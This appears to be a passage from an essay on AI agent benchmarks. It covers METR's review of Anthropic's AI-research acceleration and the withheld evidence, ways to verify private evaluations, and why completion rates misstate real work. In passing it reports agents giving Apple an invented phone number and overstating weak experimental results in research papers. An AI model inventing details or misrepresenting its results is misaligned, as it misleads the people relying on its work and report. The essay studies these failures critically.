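The ratio also depends on how typical the earlier period was. If an index rose 8 points a year at first and 15.2 points a year later, the ratio is 1.9. But if the early years were unusually slow and 10 points a year would have been normal, the later rate is only 1.5 times the normal one. METR lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration, and Naam thinks much of Anthropic's speedup came from catching up with its competitors.

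METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Both claims can be true, because a company also spends money on staff, data and experiments. Together, the claims make it harder to say how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The index's focus on easily checked tasks may exaggerate improvement in real work, but METR also saw evidence that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Naam, by contrast, argues that benchmarks overstate what agents do at work. Both can be true, because an index can overstate the level of ability and still understate how fast its effects are growing. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI scores have no constant unit,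 an objection that also applies to a figure like "1.9 times as fast".

### Why the public can't check the result

METR saw much more than index scores. Its list of sources, which Thezvi reproduces, includes sample tasks with rubric answers and the amount agents spent on them, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents on autonomous research. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

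METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

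Readers can see the ratio of 1.9 and its interval, but they can't inspect the tasks, test other explanations with the internal data, or judge whether the unpublished evidence is as strong as METR believes. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR's researchers had seen the evidence and still disagreed about how to interpret it.

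Published summaries can give the wrong impression. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons to keep their measurements private. Other developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, so private tasks stay useful for longer. Records of real work can contain unreleased code, security weaknesses or personal information, and removing these may also remove the details that made a task difficult.

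Sam McCandlish is concerned about helping other companies speed up, partly for safety reasons. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said that helping them would worsen the risks METR worries about. If AI is accelerating AI research, this is a serious argument, even for people who want Anthropic to be more open.

Concern about competitors justifies some redactions much better than others. A description of a new training method might help a competitor, but the number of abandoned sessions or the error rate of a judging model probably wouldn't. Keeping tasks secret protects a benchmark only from outsiders. The company that owns the tasks can still train on similar ones, and nobody else can check whether it has.

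Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wants companies to compete on transparency. OpenAI, which published the success rates he uses, argues that AI companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is accelerating AI development. OpenAI's disclosures are more detailed than Anthropic's, but outsiders still can't verify them.

### How private evidence could become easier to check

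The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish success rates for each kind and length of task, along with the number of tasks in each group. They could do this without revealing the tasks themselves. In the invented example, these figures would have explained the whole gap between 76% and 40%.

Companies could also run the same models, perhaps five, on a public benchmark and a fixed internal test, using the same harness. Anyone could then see whether the two ranked the models alike and whether a gain on one usually came with a gain on the other. This wouldn't work directly for old sessions, which are hard to replay. But a company could have its session judge grade some public benchmark runs and publish how often the judge agreed with the benchmark's own tests. That would separate differences in grading from differences in the work.

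Sample tasks help readers understand what a rate measures if the company picks them at random. A few impressive examples don't show how the other sessions went. If reviewers regraded 100 random sessions and found that 76 had succeeded, the margin of error would be about 8 points, which is small enough to reveal a badly inflated rate. The reviewers could work on site and publish only their verdicts, so confidential code would stay at the company.

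Independent reruns are the best check on a fixed test because they don't rely on the model developer's account. They can reveal a setup mistake or a lucky run, as long as the evaluator has access to the same model. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to rerun a test on an unreleased model, and the developer may change the model before releasing it.

With a held-out set, an outside organisation holds the tasks and the company doesn't see them in advance. SWE-Bench Pro's held-out tasks could work this way if Scale Labs published the scores. But if the model runs on the company's own servers, the tasks pass through them during the test. The evaluator then needs the company to promise not to keep the tasks, or has to replace them regularly.

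Outside auditors can examine evidence that can't be published, and they can catch basic mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which a reader of the summary couldn't have discovered. METR also recommended a larger sample, a different framing and more detailed answer options.

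An audit's independence depends on its terms. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. A company that can withdraw access has some influence over its auditor even if it pays nothing. It would help if the auditor, or a third party, decided which redactions were necessary. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested a more forceful option, which is for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Thezvi supports this and argues that Congress should want to see METR's full report.

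## What a completion rate says about real work

An 80% completion rate on a programming benchmark implies that an agent can do 80% of a programmer's job only if the tasks represent the job, work that passes is usable, people can find the failures without much effort, and the finished tasks add up to the whole job. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

### Work that benchmarks leave out

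If a benchmark covers every kind of work in a job but in the wrong proportions, readers can correct for that if they have the success rate for each kind. They can't correct for work the benchmark leaves out. Suppose the tasks resemble 60% of what a programmer does, and an agent completes 80% of them. The agent can then do 48% of the job plus an unknown share of the untested 40%, so its total could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

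Benchmarks tend to leave out certain features of real work. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals can change partway through, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. METR has acknowledged similar limits in its original task suite. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

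Witkin's conclusion that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers seems too strong. OpenAI's agents doubled their estimated success rate on real two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026, so scores on tidy tasks and success on real ones have at least risen over the same period. But he is right that, given the list, the time horizon can't be read as a share of anyone's job.

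In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to cover some of the missing work with tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. As Newsroom America reported, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is close to a real job, because METR's staff do it themselves and would use a good design. A result of zero is still hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the same staff would call useful. It also doesn't show whether a rejected design needed an hour of repairs or was worthless. Tasks like these have no answer key, so people have to judge the work, which makes the results slower to produce and easier to dispute.

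Models may lag on such work because the training that improved their coding and mathematics relies on answers a computer can check. That training is harder to apply to work where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. More training of this kind could therefore raise completion rates on checkable tasks while doing less for the rest of the job.

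### Unusable passes and hidden failures

In its small 2025 comparison of tests with human review, METR found that code can work and still not be usable as it stands. The same problem occurs outside programming. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks in an environment with emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and grades safety as well as results. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that about 10% of attempts with a generally correct result still failed at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. In 79.5% of cases, they did not consider that somebody had to pick up a child from school.

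An agent that fails 20% of the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. Let H be the time a person needs to do the task, r the time it takes to write the request and check the result, and p the agent's success rate. If the person notices every failure and then does the task from scratch, the average time per task is

r + (1 − p)H

An agent saves time only if instructing it and checking its work takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time a person needs to do the task. Suppose a task takes a person one hour, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the person redoes the task when it fails. With 10 minutes of instructing and checking, the average time per task is 22 minutes. With 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

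By the same formula, an agent with a low completion rate can be well worth having. If it succeeds 40% of the time and takes only 5 minutes to instruct and check, the average time per task is 41 minutes. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Yet when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the agents are far more useful than a success rate below 50% might imply.

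People don't notice every failure. If an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and a reviewer catches three-quarters of the failures, the reviewer accepts 80 good results and 5 bad ones, so about 6% of the accepted work is wrong. Udinmwen notes that at OpenAI, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct.

Checking may also take longer when an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all. Skipping review saves time at first, but it leaves any failures for someone else to find later.

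### When tasks depend on one another

An agent that completes 8 of 10 unrelated tasks leaves 8 finished pieces of work. But if the ten tasks are stages of one project, and each needs the earlier ones to be right, an agent with an independent 80% chance at each stage finishes the project about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately uses workflows whose parts depend on one another, and warns that small errors can accumulate over many steps.

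The 11% figure is too pessimistic if the agent notices its mistakes, or if a person repairs each failed stage before the next begins. But that person has to understand every stage well enough to repair it, so the job still needs someone who could do most of it.

Some of a job also happens before there is a task to complete. Somebody has to decide what is worth doing, divide it up, and recognise when the plan isn't working. A completion rate doesn't measure this work, because the benchmark's makers did it when they wrote the tasks.

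### Testing whole projects

Evaluators can test all four conditions together by giving an agent a real project and watching it closely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open-world evaluation. The agent typically works with live services or users on something that would take a person days or weeks. Evaluators use only one or a few projects and study the logs rather than calculate a score. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested.

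A project doesn't need all these features. Anthropic's experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler took place in a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was a single long project that people could help with and study in detail.

For their own first evaluation, the researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which included signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through Apple's review. The agent succeeded, though a person had to step in once when it forgot where to find certain credentials. The project cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number.

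A benchmark would have recorded this as one pass, or as one failure if it allowed no help with the credentials. A company considering such an agent would probably care more about the phone number and the wasted $975. Projects like this can also show what an agent can do when trivial obstacles don't stop it. In a single project, a person can solve a CAPTCHA and let the agent continue, but this is impractical across hundreds of benchmark runs, so an agent that gets stuck on one fails the task even if it could have done everything else.

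However, one project is very weak evidence about reliability. The 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend using these evaluations to rank models, because two runs of the same agent could differ more than runs of two different agents. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent accomplished on its own, so they ask evaluators to document every intervention. Repeating the project a year later wouldn't give a clean comparison either, because the agent may find more help online by then.

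### Two research projects that the authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a similar approach to test whether agents could do a researcher's job. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for computing power, and full internet access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper.

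The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also understood the questions and proposed directions close to those in the original papers. But the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some hand-picked and some synthetic, and presented the negative results as substantive findings even though the experiments were too small to support them.

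Each agent dropped its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. AI reviewers read the agents' drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also ignored the page limit, so neither paper met the technical requirements for submission.

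If the researchers had graded the project's engineering tasks separately, the agents would presumably have had a very high completion rate. The project still failed, because the hard part was deciding which experiments would answer the question and when to start again. More tokens raise scores on many benchmarks, but a larger budget probably wouldn't have fixed this, since the agents spent less than half of their model budget.

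Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviews are unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 aren't borderline, and both reviewers were confident. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

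The comparison with people is less clear. The original authors had months, so the result doesn't show that a good researcher would have written an acceptable paper in six days. But the agents finished with hours to spare, so more time alone might not have helped them. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test several on a larger set of papers.

### More code and less human review

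A company can also measure whether its overall output rises when people start using agents, instead of scoring individual tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company with a "2x mandate", a target of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI came to write about 90% of them.

The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others, but a merge is weaker evidence of quality when almost a third of changes get no human review.

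Output rose under the mandate, but this before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of telling developers to produce more. The increase probably didn't come mostly from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, because the AI-written changes had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. The figures also don't measure whether customers got three times as much useful software.

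Attributing the extra code to AI requires a good estimate of what the same people would have done without it. A programmer who starts using an agent because a big project is about to begin would have written more code anyway.

Randomised trials address that problem by randomly deciding when developers may use AI. METR's first such trial found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed them up, but that METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed that work up, so the raw data probably understates the gain. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task a poor measure of how much they get done.

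### Why benchmarks can both overstate and understate

Completion rates may make agents look more useful than they are. A task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, the software behind Terminal-Bench, is also a platform for training models. Naam makes a related argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on the much shorter tasks that agents reliably complete inside AI companies.

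Completion rates could instead understate what models can do, because small budgets and poor harnesses limit them. Cotra points to projects from early 2026 in which agents wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game. These would have taken a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured time horizons. The results weren't perfect, and all of the projects were very well specified, so they are little evidence of how agents would do on work like the two NeurIPS papers.

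The same completion rate can understate what a model is able to do and overstate how much usable work it would deliver. Suppose a model completes 60% of a benchmark's tasks under a tight budget. With a larger budget and a better harness it would complete 80%, but only half of those results, or 40% of all tasks, would be good enough to use. The published 60% is then 20 points below what the model can get past the grader and 20 points above the share of tasks for which it would deliver usable work. The underestimate should matter more to a safety evaluator, and the overestimate to a manager planning next year's staffing.
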